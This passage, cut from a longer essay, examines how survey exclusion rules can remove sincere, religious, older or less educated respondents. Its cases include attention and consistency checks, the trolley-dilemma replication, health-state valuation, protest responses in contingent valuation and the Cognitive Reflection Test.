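| Southern | 1.00 (9.35) | 1.39 (about 3 million) | 1.85 (about 690,000) |
| Western | 1.23 (about 150 billion) | 1.17 (about 10³⁰) | 1.15 (about 5 × 10¹⁸) |

In the Southern cluster, dropping the familiarity rule raised the Bayes factor from an inconclusive 9.35 to about 3 million, which is overwhelming evidence. The change is less dramatic than it looks, because 9.35 was only just short of the threshold and would have crossed it if Bago and colleagues had assumed a slightly different likely effect size. A Bayes factor also grows with the sample when an effect is real, and restoring the familiar participants more than doubled the sample for Study 2 as a whole. But the interaction itself also became larger. Bago and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought that knowing the dilemmas would weaken people's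 reactions.

The familiarity rule therefore removed people who responded differently, at least outside the West. The difference was largest in the East, where participants familiar with the dilemma showed an interaction of two points and unfamiliar ones showed none. These estimates are rough, and their intervals come close to overlapping. Bago and colleagues offer two explanations. Having met the dilemma before may change how people feel or reason about it, in which case the rule removes an influence on their judgments. Or familiarity may go along with something else that shapes people's answers, such as education, in which case the rule removes a type of person. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

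When Bago and colleagues dropped every exclusion rule, they found strong evidence for the interaction in the Eastern cluster too, but only for the trolley stories. For the speedboat stories, the evidence was strong in the West and inconclusive elsewhere, as it had been with all the rules applied. They could only speculate about whether the larger sample explained the Eastern result. With every rule applied, the trolley part of Study 2 had only 323 participants from the Eastern cluster, while the plan called for at least 1,800. The inconclusive Eastern result for the trolley stories was therefore partly a product of the filter, and it was not evidence that the interaction is absent there.

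The unfiltered data are also the best evidence that the rules removed some noise. Bago and colleagues measured the effect of intention alone by comparing the trap-door story with the standard switch. With all the rules applied, intention lowered ratings by 0.99 points in the East, 1.47 in the South and 1.46 in the West. Putting back familiar participants changed these figures only a little, but putting back everyone reduced them to 0.39, 0.89 and 0.72. One would expect this drop if many of the other excluded participants had not understood the story, but also if they had understood it and did not think intention mattered.

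The strict rules may also have obscured differences between cultures. Bago and colleagues had predicted that the interaction would be stronger in collectivist societies, where people put more weight on the group. They found no clear evidence of this with their planned exclusions. Without exclusions, they found moderate evidence in two of their tests, though they warn that they had not planned this analysis. They advise other researchers to be careful with strict criteria, which "may be entirely unnecessary and even hurt the discovery of new effects".

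Readers can easily miss how much the study's conclusions depend on the filter. The abstract calls the Southern evidence for the interaction inconclusive, depending on the exclusion criteria, but the paper's conclusion counts the South as a successful replication. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a later review, reports that people in "all 45 countries" were more willing to accept the sacrifice in the switch dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma. Bago and colleagues tested that difference in three clusters, not country by country, and some countries had few people left to test. A chart of the trolley interaction by country shows Japan, Malaysia and Chile only when familiar participants are included.

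### Who took part

The participants did not represent their countries even before filtering. Laboratories recruited whoever was convenient, mostly university students, and the average age was 26. Another 13,359 people started the survey but did not finish it, and the paper does not report which clusters they came from.

The Eastern sample was also highly educated, with about 75% reporting higher education, compared with 49% in the South and 38% in the West. The Western figure is probably low because many participants were still studying for a first degree (the Americans were 21 on average). Given the Eastern sample's education level, a lack of schooling is unlikely to be the main reason nearly half of it failed the attention check. A sample with more people who had little schooling might well have failed more often, but this study cannot show whether it would.

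The study also does not show that the people it excluded held different moral views. The analysis of familiar participants comes closest, but it measures how strongly people react to force and intention, not whether they think it right to sacrifice one person for five. The paper reports no separate results for people who failed the attention check or said they were confused. It also breaks down the exclusions only by cluster, although participants reported their religion, income and education, and rated how religious they were from 1 to 10. Bago and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so other researchers could compare the ratings of those who passed and failed each rule, and check whether devout participants failed more often than others in the same country.

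## Attention and consistency checks in opinion surveys

Political scientists who study American public opinion have compared the age, education and race of people who pass attention checks with those of people who fail them. The trolley study does not include this comparison.

### Who fails attention checks

*Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* (Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues, 2019) studied an online survey of 2,725 adults in California that had three attention checks. First, respondents had to type the word "government" in a text box below a list of political activities. Later, one row in a grid of policy questions was an instruction to select "I'm indifferent", and a row in another grid was an instruction to select "Disagree Strongly". Respondents who failed a check could not continue, and 36% failed one of the three.

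Li, a co-author, gives the failure rates by group. The first three columns show the share of people who failed a check among those who reached it.

| | Typing a word | First grid | Second grid | Any check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 | 23.1% | 25.3% | 18.5% | 53.2% |
| Over 65 | 16.3% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 20.5% |
| No high school diploma | 16.2% | 17.9% | 21.8% | 46.2% |
| Postgraduate degree | 20.8% | 8.3% | 3.8% | 30.2% |
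| Women | 21.5% | 10.2% | 9.1% | 35.9% |
| Men | 20.7% | 11.0% | 8.6% | 35.5% |

Young people and less educated people failed the checks more often, while men and women failed at about the same rate. People over 65 were about 1.7 times as likely to finish the survey as people under 25.

The text box accounted for 575 of the 975 failures, and 96% of the people who failed it left it empty. Alvarez and colleagues suspect that many of them overlooked the box or thought the request was senseless, since respondents were told that the grids were for quality control but not that the box was. People without a high school diploma failed the text box check less often than people with postgraduate degrees. The survey may therefore have turned away many people who were reading the questions properly.

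The researchers also replaced people who failed the checks, recruiting until about 1,700 people had passed every check, with minimum numbers for each gender, age group and level of education. For example, new young recruits who passed took the places of young people who had failed. Money played a part in the decision, because the polling firm, which had recommended the checks, did not charge for anyone who failed them.

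Older voters did worse, however, in the Orange County survey that Li and Alvarez compared with voting records. Allowing for other traits, voters aged 65 or over were 12 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to pass the grid check, and 16 points less likely to pass the check hidden in a question about news websites. Voters with postgraduate degrees were again more likely to pass than those who had not gone beyond high school, by 11 points on the grid check and 24 points on the news check.

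In Orange County, Black voters were 19 percentage points less likely than white voters to pass the grid check, Hispanic voters 12 points less likely and Asian voters 11 points less likely. The survey was offered only in English, so difficulty with English may explain part of the gap for Hispanic and Asian voters, but the analysis did not include respondents' native language. Neither Californian study breaks down failures by religion.

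Other surveys have found similar but not identical patterns. In 2014, Adam Berinsky, Michele Margolis and Michael Sances found that young, Black, male and less educated respondents were all more likely to fail attention checks, according to *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026). Berinsky and his colleagues also catalogued papers by other researchers who used attention checks, and Li reports that four in five of those papers dropped the people who failed.

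Attention checks may also remove people for traits that censuses don't record. In *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023) compared 919 people who had met all the requirements of a long study with 33 who had failed its attention checks. The checks were lenient multiple-choice questions about the next questionnaire. People could try again after a wrong answer, so only those who needed many attempts failed. These 33 reported more symptoms of ADHD, autism and obsessive-compulsive disorder than the others, and slightly less conscientiousness.

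That result is suggestive at best. The excluded group is tiny, and its scores come from the same questionnaires that its members may have filled out carelessly. Random answers average near the middle of a scale, which raises the average for any symptom that most people rarely report. Carelessness alone could therefore make a group appear to have more symptoms.

### Carelessness or lack of interest

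People who failed the grid checks in the first Californian survey knew less about state politics, reported fewer political activities and had weaker opinions. Alvarez and colleagues scored the strength of each person's views on six policies from 0 to 6. After adjusting for age, education, gender and region, people who failed the first grid check scored about 0.7 points lower than people who passed every check, and people who failed the second scored about 1.1 points lower.

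Respondents who ticked "I'm indifferent" may have been trying to get through the survey, or they may really have been indifferent. If their weak opinions were genuine, dropping them would remove moderate views, which few people would think of as dissent, and make the public look more polarized than it is. Reweighting by age and education would not correct this.

Another part of the survey offers some evidence of carelessness. Alvarez and colleagues showed respondents a list of organizations and asked how many they supported, without asking which. Some respondents, chosen at random, saw one extra entry, such as a group campaigning to reduce immigration. Because the assignment was random, the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who support the extra organization. Everyone then answered the same question about a second list, with the extra entry shown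 only to those who had not seen it the first time.

For one such group, estimated support from the two lists was 36% and 25% among people who passed every check, but −3% and 60% among people who later failed a grid check. Real support is very unlikely to change that much between two questions. The estimates for people who failed are rough, because only about 100 of them saw each longer list, but their individual answers also suggest that the estimates don't reflect real support. Of those who failed and had answered zero to the first list, between 68% and 84% answered zero to the second, depending on the version they saw. The range among people who passed was 53% to 64%.

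Alvarez and colleagues conclude that the people who failed were mostly shirking rather than uninterested in politics. Someone who supports no organizations would also answer zero twice, although the lists included the Red Cross and the Salvation Army, which few people oppose. Those who failed were probably careless, but some may have been giving their real views.

### The case for measuring attention

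A person who skips the text in an experiment cannot react to it. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, measured how much this matters. They gave every participant a short news-style passage, for example about making publicly funded research free to read, and asked factual questions about it. They then repeated other researchers' published experiments. In one, participants read about a man on welfare who was either unmotivated or injured at work, and said whether the rules should be tighter for people like him.

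Calling the man lazy raised support for tighter rules by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 among participants who answered none of the three factual questions correctly, and by 0.58 among those who answered all three correctly. A study that averages over both groups will underestimate how strongly the story affects people who read it, and might miss a weaker effect.

This check has two advantages over the one in the trolley study. First, it comes before the experiment. A check afterwards can bias the comparison between groups, because different versions of a story may cause different people to fail. Second, it asks about an unrelated passage, so nobody fails for ignoring a detail they consider morally irrelevant. Kane and colleagues found that only age and race consistently predicted performance, and only modestly, while party, ideology and interest in politics did not.

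But they suggest estimating the effect separately for each score, rather than discarding everyone who gets a question wrong. In their nationally representative sample, only 19% answered all three questions correctly, so a strict filter would have removed about four in five people. As with the trolley check, the argument for strictness applies to studies of how people react to a text, not to surveys of what a population thinks.

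### Pairs of opposite statements

Questionnaire designers use pairs of opposite statements to catch careless respondents and to correct for a habit of agreeing. Suppose someone answers 4 on a five-point scale, meaning "agree", to both "Lying is always wrong" and "Lying is often acceptable". The researcher reverses the second score by subtracting it from 6, which gives 2. The average is then 3, the neutral point, so the habit cancels out. Averaging keeps the respondent in the data as someone without a clear view, whereas using the same pair as a filter removes them.

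Two statements can contradict each other and still leave room for other opinions. The Cooperative Election Study, a large annual survey of Americans, asks respondents whether they support always allowing abortion as a matter of choice and whether they support making it illegal in all circumstances. A person who wants abortion to be legal in some cases can consistently oppose both. Blatte and Schaffner therefore counted respondents as inconsistent only if they supported both, and did the same for proposals to increase and to decrease the number of police by 10%.

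On each topic, 5% of respondents contradicted themselves in this way in 2020 and 6% in 2022. YouGov, the company that ran the survey, had already removed people who answered too fast, skipped too many questions, gave too many identical answers in a row or typed nonsense. The number of careless respondents is probably higher, because someone who chooses "support" or "oppose" at random supports both halves of a pair only one time in four. Checking two pairs would therefore identify about 44% of such people.

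About 2% of respondents contradicted themselves on both topics, and they showed clear signs of carelessness. They finished the survey seven or eight minutes faster than people who contradicted themselves once, and only about 60% of them took the follow-up survey after the election, compared with more than 85% of people who never contradicted themselves. The 7% to 8% who contradicted themselves once were much more like consistent respondents, and finished only two or three minutes faster than them. A filter that removes people for a single contradiction would mostly remove this larger group, whose answers show weaker evidence of carelessness.

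In the 2021 survey, Blatte and Schaffner asked some of the people who had contradicted themselves about police spending whether they had meant to support both proposals. Of these, 53% said yes and 47% said no. Blatte and Schaffner take the no answers as support for their reading, and note that deliberate mischief should have produced a clear majority for yes. However, random clicking would also produce an almost even split, and people who habitually agree would tend to say yes again, so the answers cannot show how many contradictions were sincere. The published numbers are also inconsistent, because the two experimental groups add up to 1,215 people, but they report that only 1,024 were eligible.

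The question did not make people more careful either. On the abortion items a few pages later, 33% of those who had received it contradicted themselves again, compared with 35% of those who had not. Researchers who hope to keep careless respondents by prompting them cannot rely on this method.

More demanding consistency tests flag many people who are paying attention. In the first Californian survey, Alvarez and colleagues asked respondents to compare policies for preventing deadlock in the state legislature, two at a time. Some gave circular answers, preferring one policy to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Li reports that, among respondents with a clear preference in every comparison, 38% of those who failed an attention check gave circular answers, as did 25% of those who passed all three checks. Most people have probably never thought about legislative deadlock,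 and many moral dilemmas in surveys are just as unfamiliar.

### Sincere reasons for agreeing with both

Some people agree with opposed statements for reasons other than carelessness. A respondent may agree that abortion should be banned to express her view that it is a grave wrong, and also agree that the state should leave the choice to women because she believes that too. Strictly speaking, she has misread the first statement, which is about law, as one about morality. Her answers still contain two sincere judgments, and removing them would discard a position that differs from both sides'.

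Respondents can also agree with a statement out of politeness or trust in whoever wrote it. Someone who politely says yes to two opposing statements reveals little about their views on the topic, so their answers are closer to noise than to dissent. But this habit may be more common in some groups than in others, and filtering out these respondents would then change each group's share of the sample. Reverse scoring handles the habit without removing anyone.

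Translation causes a different problem. Reverse-worded statements often rely on negatives, and a respondent who misses a "not" or reads a double negative as a single one will seem to contradict herself. In 2003, Nancy Wong, Aric Rindfleisch and James Burroughs found that mixing ordinary and reverse-worded statements interfered with a materialism scale used across the United States and several East Asian countries. Replacing the statements with questions, which does not require excluding respondents, reduced the problem.

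Finally, cultures may differ in how they treat contradiction. Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett argued in 1999 that Chinese people are more inclined than Americans to see some truth in both of two opposed claims, while Americans tend to choose one. If they are right, a contradiction filter would remove more Chinese respondents than American ones even if both groups read with equal care. This effect is most plausible for broad moral statements, such as "People should obey their parents" and "People should follow their own conscience", and much less plausible for proposals to allow every abortion and to ban every abortion.

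### How careless answers distort data on small groups

Keeping every answer can misrepresent minorities too. Imagine a survey of 60,000 people in which 600 belong to a small group and 600 non-members answer at random. If a single yes-or-no question asks about membership, about 300 of those non-members will say yes. The survey then counts about 900 members, a third of them wrongly. The same 300 people would barely change a result for the whole sample.

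The 2022 Cooperative Election Study seems to contain a case of this. Of its 60,000 respondents, 839 identified as transgender, and 240 of these (29%) contradicted themselves at least once, about three times the rate in the full sample. Blatte and Schaffner argue that some of the 240 ticked the wrong answer about their identity. They do not think that being transgender makes people contradict themselves.

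Their recalled votes fit this explanation. Among respondents who identified as transgender and said they had voted in the 2020 presidential election, 18% of those with no contradictions reported voting for Donald Trump, compared with 34% of those with one and 45% of those with two. The last figure is close to what random clicking would produce. Joe Biden's lead in the whole group was 59 points, and it rose to 69 when Blatte and Schaffner excluded everyone who had contradicted themselves. On these figures, careless respondents made a small minority look more like the rest of the country than it was.

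Weighting can make this worse by giving careless respondents extra influence, because they tend to resemble the people pollsters struggle to recruit. Respondents who contradicted themselves were younger than others, and less likely to be white or to have a college degree. In 2020, the survey's weights counted each person with two contradictions as 1.38 people on average, compared with 0.98 for consistent respondents.

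For larger groups, the effect is smaller and its direction is harder to predict. Leaving out people who had contradicted themselves raised Trump's share of the vote among Hispanic respondents by 1.8 points. Blatte and Schaffner cite earlier work by Kennedy and colleagues, who used a broader definition of bad data and found that removing it lowered approval of Trump among Hispanics by five points. The two studies measured different things, so their results do not conflict.

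The case for filtering is strong here because the doubt concerns a fact about the respondent and not only an opinion. But some of the 240 people were presumably transgender, and some of those may have voted for Trump. The filter removes them along with the people who clicked at random, so it may exaggerate how united transgender respondents are. Asking about identity a second time, in different words, would test the doubtful answer directly without relying on the respondent's political opinions.

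### Bad respondents who pass and good ones who fail

The most common checks would not have solved the problem. Pew Research Center examined 62,639 interviews from six online samples and looked for "bogus respondents", people who said they lived outside the country, gave several written answers that did not fit the question, took the survey more than once, or approved of everything they were asked about. They made up 7% of a sample recruited from a website for paid online tasks, an average of 5% in three panels that anyone could join, and an average of 1% in two panels recruited by postal address.

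In one question, respondents had to choose "Silver" to show they were paying attention, and 84% of the bogus respondents did. A speed check did no better, since 87% of them took a reasonable amount of time. Both checks together still passed 76%. On the paid-task website, bogus respondents took longer than others, with a median of 701 seconds compared with 489. Pew concluded that some of them were trying hard to give acceptable answers. Another research team suggested that respondents who hide their location may be slow because they have trouble reading English. If so, a rule against odd written answers could catch them, but it could also catch genuine residents who are still learning the language.

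Many people who fail attention checks still give accurate answers, and not only about voting. Li and Alvarez compared the birth years that Orange County voters reported with those in the official register. The reported year was correct for 93% of those who failed the grid check and 96% of those who passed.

Li and Alvarez recommend keeping people who fail attention checks, testing whether the results change with attention, and including a measure of attention in the analysis if they do. This only works if the survey lets people continue after a failed check. The Orange County survey did, so its researchers could compare people who passed with people who failed throughout. The earlier Californian survey stopped people who failed, so nobody knows how they would have answered the remaining questions.

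## "Irrational" answers and refusals in health and environmental valuation

To help governments decide which medical treatments to fund and which wetlands to protect, economists estimate how much people value health or nature by asking members of the public to make trade-offs. They also test whether each person's answers fit the economic theory of rational choice, and often discard the answers that do not. Someone who consistently follows a strict moral rule can also fail such a test, just like someone who contradicts herself on paired statements.

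### How surveys put a number on illness

Health agencies often compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) they produce. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a health state valued at 0.7 counts as 0.7. Being dead has a value of 0, and states that people consider worse than being dead have negative values. Many countries have a value set, which lists a value for every state that a standard questionnaire can describe. One such questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, grades mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression from 1 (no problems) to 5 (the worst level). The state 21111 is a slight problem with walking and no other problems, and 55555 is the worst state.

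Researchers often find the values by time trade-off. They ask a respondent to choose between t years in a state of illness and a shorter life in full health, then vary the shorter life until both seem equally good. If the shorter life is then x years, the value of the illness is x/t. In *Health-related quality of life associated with daytime and nocturnal hypoglycaemic events*, for example, respondents might choose between 27 years in full health and 30 years with diabetes and one mild attack of low blood sugar a month. A respondent who finds these equally good gives the condition a value of 27/30, or 0.9.

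In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between options that differ in several features. A survey might offer a medical test that costs £10 after a four-week wait, or one that costs £40 after a one-week wait. Researchers infer values from many such choices instead of asking respondents to state them. If people split evenly between these two tests, avoiding three weeks of waiting is worth about £30 to a typical respondent.

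### A rule with no exchange rate

A preference is lexicographic if it ranks one consideration above any amount of another. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter, and by their second only when the first letters match. For example, a man who refuses to give up any of his life would choose ten years in severe pain over nine years in full health. He still cares about pain, and would choose the healthy life if both were ten years long.

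His choices are orderly in that he can compare any two lives and his preferences are never circular. But he violates continuity, an axiom of the standard theory that here requires a large enough gain in health to make up for a slightly shorter life. Economists rely on continuity because they define x/t by the point where the two lives seem equally good, and he has no such point. He prefers ten healthy years to ten years in pain, but prefers the ten years in pain to any healthy life even a day shorter.

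Researchers usually record such a person as valuing every state at 10/10, or 1, and call him a non-trader. A value of 1 literally means that constant pain is as good as full health, which he does not believe. Keeping his answers at 1 therefore misrepresents his view, but deleting them removes a sincere view from the data.

A common filter removes anyone who gives every state the same value, so it removes people who are unwilling to trade life-years along with people who clicked the same button throughout. *The impact of adding an extra dimension to a preference-based measure* removed people who valued all states identically unless the value was 1, because those answers may reflect an unwillingness to trade life-years instead of a failure to understand. It made no such exception for people who valued every state as worse than dead, although someone could sincerely hold that view too.

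### Reasons behind "irrational" choices

Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, objected to removing people whose choices look irrational. Researchers had been deleting respondents who seemed to have lexicographic preferences or who failed a test of non-satiation, which means preferring more of a good thing to less. Lancsar and Louviere argued that some answers labelled irrational are not, and that deleting them can discard valid preferences, bias the sample and make the estimates less precise.

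They also suggested that random utility theory, which economists already use to analyse these experiments, may be able to account for such answers. In this theory, the value someone places on an option has a stable part and a random part that varies from one choice to the next. In the most common version, if one option's stable value is higher by d, the chance of choosing the other option is 1/(1 + eᵈ). When d is 2, this chance is about 12%, so about one person in eight would fail a test question with that gap even if everyone had the same sensible preferences. Since the model already allows for such slips, deleting the people who made them makes the public look more decisive than it is. This argument does not apply to the man who never trades life-years, because his answers are not random slips.

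*Rationalising the 'irrational'* (Ryan, Watson and Entwistle, 2009) looked for the reasons behind seemingly irrational answers by having people think aloud during a discrete choice experiment. Standard tests classed some people as irrational whose comments showed that they were not. Many who seemed to prefer less of a good thing had assumed something the question did not state. For example, some chose a more expensive medical test because they expected it to be better. Healthcare Economist's *Think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009) quotes one of them citing the saying "pay cheap, pay dear".

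Another respondent was unemployed and could not afford £48. This respondent considered cost at first, but gradually stopped because neither option was affordable. A researcher who saw only the choices might conclude that money was unimportant to this person. Ryan and colleagues also found that people who seemed to decide by a single feature cared a great deal about that feature, and were not just trying to save effort.

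These findings show that rationality tests can misclassify people, but not how often this happens in other surveys. They also do not show that researchers can take every sincere answer at face value. Someone who assumes that a higher price means better quality is not answering the question the researchers meant to ask, and the researchers may then model a high price as attractive in itself. Telling respondents that the tests they are choosing between are equally accurate would fix this without removing anyone.

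Refusals to trade can have ordinary reasons too. In *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods*, a think-aloud study about mental well-being, nine participants would not give up any years to escape a state that seemed good enough. One woman was content with not feeling well all of the time because she thought life in general was like that. Another participant disliked the idea of full mental well-being, which implied a value above 1 for some other states. The method does not allow such values.

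### Religious refusal to trade

Most religions teach that people have a duty to preserve their God-given lives, but in time trade-off they have to imagine giving up part of their lives. Jakubczyk, Golicki and Niewada (2016), in *The impact of a belief in life after death on health-state preferences*, studied the effect of this conflict in Poland, where most people are Catholic. They used a 2008 survey in which 321 people each valued 23 health states from an earlier version of the EQ-5D. About a third definitely believed in life after death, and about another third thought it likely.

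Definite believers had almost twice the odds of refusing any trade that non-believers had, and a third lower odds of calling a state worse than death. Less certain believers showed smaller differences in the same directions. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for demographic traits. Illness lowered definite believers' values by about 0.14 less than it lowered other people's.

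Carelessness does not seem to explain this. In a working paper on the same data, *(Belief in) life after death impacts the utility of life before it* (2016), Jakubczyk and colleagues report that religious respondents found the task harder and spent slightly longer on it, though the difference in time was not statistically significant.

Jakubczyk and colleagues nevertheless recommend removing the effect of religiosity from the value set, which would lower the values by 0.05 on average. They suspect that the effect is an artefact of the time trade-off method and would vanish with another method. This is plausible for a believer who wants relief from pain as much as anyone does but will not give up part of her life to get it, but less so for one who thinks that illness does little to reduce the worth of a life, because a high value then accurately records her view.

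Other studies do not settle which kind of believer is more common. In *The Effect of Perspective, Duration, and Views on Death on the Valuation of Severe Health States*, religious affiliation made no difference to which states people ranked below death when the researchers did not say how long the states would last. This suggests an artefact, but the same study found that people who called states worse than dead tended to be less religious and more supportive of euthanasia, which points to a real difference in outlook. *Do time trade-off values fully capture attitudes that are relevant to health-related choices?* reports that earlier research had linked religion to both lower and higher values.

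A shift of 0.05 can affect who gets treatment. Suppose removing the religious effect lowers the value of some illness from 0.75 to 0.70. Restoring a patient to full health for ten years would then gain 3 QALYs instead of 2.5, while keeping a patient alive for ten years with the illness would gain 7 instead of 7.5. The correction therefore favours curing illness over prolonging the lives of people who are ill, a trade-off on which many believers disagree with other people. The interviewing method can change values more than religion did in Poland. *Time trade-off* (Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues, 2013) reports that values are 0.10 to 0.15 higher when interviewers change the number of healthy years one step at a time than when they alternate between high and low numbers.

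### Missing interviews in the United Arab Emirates

Papadimitropoulos, Elbarazi and colleagues (2015), in *An Investigation of the Feasibility and Cultural Appropriateness of Stated Preference Methods*, tested the standard EQ-5D-5L interview on citizens of the United Arab Emirates. They completed 320 interviews but discarded 120 because the interviewer had not covered every part of the protocol.

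This rule was meant for judging the interviewers, but it may also have removed respondents for their beliefs. Every interviewer had failed at least once to fully demonstrate how to value a state worse than dead. When the researchers asked why, some said that respondents had been reluctant to accept that any state could be worse than dead. Papadimitropoulos and colleagues warn that the respondents they excluded may have had systematically different preferences.

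Of the 200 people kept in the sample, all Muslims, 10% valued the worst health state as worse than dead. The proportion in a comparable English study was almost three times as high. If none of the 120 excluded people would have done so, the figure for all 320 would be about 6%. The filter may therefore have made Emiratis look more like the English than they are.

But the interviews in the 2015 study also show that religious belief need not prevent people from trading. At least 70 of the 200 participants mentioned destiny or said that health, life and death are in God's hands, yet only 2% of all valuations involved a refusal to give up any time. In *The effect of religion on the perception of health states among adults*, a later analysis of interviews with 200 Emiratis, 81% said that spiritual or religious beliefs influenced how they saw states of health.

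They also answered carefully. One question compared two health states, one of which was better in three respects and no worse in the others, and 199 of the 200 chose the better state. But their priorities differed from those of other populations. Most rated mobility as the most important of the five dimensions and pain and anxiety as the least, whereas in England pain and anxiety ranked highest. An agreement check based on English answers would have counted this ranking as a mistake.

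Ten years later, Al Sayah, Roudijk and colleagues (2025) published a full value set for the country in *A Value Set for EQ-5D-5L in the United Arab Emirates*. They interviewed 1,005 adults, chosen to represent both citizens and the much larger number of foreign residents. Their value for the worst state is −0.654, compared with an average of 0.19 in the earlier study. The two studies also used different interviewing and statistical methods, so the make-up of the samples may explain only part of the gap. Because the new sample was demographically representative, only 11% of it were citizens, and Emirati views have about a ninth of the weight in the country's value set.

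### Exclusion rules in national value sets

*Exclusion Criteria in National Health State Valuation Studies* (Engel, Bansback and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 76 analyses of national surveys. The analyses excluded between 0% and 65% of respondents. Researchers often removed people for logical inconsistencies, for valuing fewer than three health states or for giving every state the same value. Some assumed these people had not understood the task, while others had chosen a statistical model that required dropping them.

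The people these filters excluded were more likely to be older, less educated and less healthy. Some of the older and less educated people may well have found the task confusing. But health services use the values to help decide which treatments to offer, and the filters reduce the influence of people who have more experience of illness than most. When Engel, Bansback and colleagues (2014) presented the review at a conference, they described a trade-off between data quality and how well the values represent society.

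The rules also differ between countries. According to *In search of a 'pan-European value set'*, Spain, Portugal and Poland excluded people who valued a logically better state more than 0.5 below a worse one. This rule tolerates small slips, and it is hard to think of a moral reason for breaking it.

Other rules come close to excluding people for their verdict. In *Utility elicitation in adults and children for allergic rhinoconjunctivitis*, a four-country survey about hay fever and asthma, the researchers removed everyone who valued any health state below 0.3. They thought such answers lacked credibility and came from people who had not been thoughtful or had misunderstood. By their published counts, this excluded 15% of respondents from the adult data and 61% from the child data, even though low values were too common in the child data to count as statistical outliers. Removing people for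 giving low values raises the average whether or not they were careless.

The choice of exclusion rule can change the level of the values without changing their order. *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease Using Vignette Development and Valuation*, a study of a rare inherited illness, recalculated its results under seven alternative exclusion rules. The average values followed the same logical pattern under every rule, but values below zero, which mean a health state is rated worse than death, appeared under only five. Whether any state was rated worse than death therefore depended partly on whose answers were kept.

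### Refusing to put a price on nature

To estimate the value of nature, economists often use contingent valuation, in which they ask people how much they would pay, for example in tax, to save a wetland from development. Some people refuse to answer, or say they would pay nothing, because they object to the question. They may think the developer should pay, or that nature should not have a price. Economists call these protest responses and usually exclude them, but they keep a zero from someone who says the wetland is worth nothing to her. Protest responses are a familiar problem, and in 2010 Jürgen Meyerhoff and Ulf Liebe published a meta-study of what determines them.

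Health economists exclude protesters too. In *Monetary Valuation of a Quality-Adjusted Life Year (QALY) for Depressive Disorders*, the researchers removed people who said they would pay nothing because "the government should pay". They describe this as standard practice and say these people had not understood that the scenario was hypothetical. Some may have misunderstood, but a person can understand the scenario and still believe that patients should not have to pay for treatment, a moral view with many supporters in countries with public health care.

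Neither excluding protesters nor counting them as zeros represents their views. Imagine 100 people, of whom 60 would pay £20 to save the wetland, 20 would pay nothing because they do not care about it, and 20 protest. The average is £15 if the researcher drops the protesters and £12 if she counts them as zeros. Dropping them has the same effect as assuming they would each pay £15, the average for everyone else. Counting them as zeros treats them like the people who do not care, although someone who thinks the wetland is beyond price probably cares about it a great deal. Researchers can also estimate what protesters would have paid from the answers of similar people, but this still attributes a price to people who may object to pricing the wetland at all.

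### Why economists leave refusals out

Economists can reply that many odd answers are mistakes. In *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology*, Ruzsa, Rencz and Brodszky (2022) ran an online time trade-off survey of 2,001 people in Hungary, who each valued five states caused by skin disease. Respondents made 39% of the valuations in ten seconds or less. Among those who didn't give all five states the same value, nearly half valued at least one milder state below the worst possible one. Few people could have a principled reason for that ranking, and a value set built on such answers wouldn't represent anyone's preferences.

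Non-traders' answers, even when sincere, don't show which illnesses are worse than others. Ruzsa and colleagues therefore left the 317 non-traders out of their main statistical model, which they based on 525 people. But they thought it reasonable for the final value set to reflect the non-traders' values, so they used those values to adjust the model's results.

Under this compromise, Ruzsa and colleagues removed people for haste and inconsistency only if they had traded, so the non-traders' share rose from 16% of those surveyed to 38% of the 842 people whose answers produced the value set. Some non-traders may have been rushing too, although they had to move the answer slider from the middle to the same end five times. Exempting refusals from a filter protects dissenters, but it can also give refusers more influence than their share of the population would.

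The most stubborn problem is that some answers can't be meaningfully averaged. One participant in the think-aloud study of mental well-being, who had experience of mental illness, would not accept the worst state however many good years came before it. Her answer implied a value of minus infinity, and a single such answer would make the average minus infinity too. To get a finite average, researchers have to drop answers like hers or replace them with a finite number. The method used in the Emirates allows no value below −1.

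A median avoids this problem because an extreme answer counts only as one person above or below the middle. In the wetland example, the median is £20 whether the researcher places the 20 protesters at the bottom or the top. But a government that wants to compare the wetland's total value with the cost of protecting it can't get that total by multiplying the median by the number of people. Researchers can still publish the number of protesters and their reasons alongside the average, so the government knows that a fifth of the people asked rejected the question.

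## Two tests of reflection and their effect on religious and less educated respondents

Economists test whether a person's choices are consistent, which does not show whether she thought about them. Two especially common tests from psychology come closer to measuring reflection. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of arithmetic puzzles with no moral content, while the Defining Issues Test asks people which considerations matter most in a moral dilemma. Psychologists mainly use both to study how people differ, but a researcher who wanted moral judgments only from reflective people could use either test as a filter by setting a minimum score.

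### Arithmetic puzzles

Shane Frederick introduced the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test in 2005. Its best-known question asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents. Many people say ten, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The other two questions are about lily pads spreading across a lake and how long machines take to make widgets. Each correct answer earns one point, for a score from 0 to 3.

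Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them students. A third scored 0 and 17% scored 3. Men averaged 1.47 and women 1.03. The gap between universities was much larger. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 48% of students answered all three questions correctly, compared with 5% at the University of Toledo. A filter that required a perfect score would pass MIT students almost ten times as often as Toledo students. These figures compare students at more and less selective universities, not people with more and less schooling, but people who never went to university would probably do no better than the Toledo students.

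A low score does not always mean a lack of reflection. Someone can distrust her first answer, think hard and still get the sum wrong. Someone else may score 3 because he has seen the puzzles before. The trolley study excluded people who already knew the material, but here that knowledge helps people pass.

Religious people also score lower on average. In 2016, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues combined 31 studies with 15,078 participants and found a correlation of −0.18 between test scores and religious belief. The correlation is modest, and many devout people score 3.

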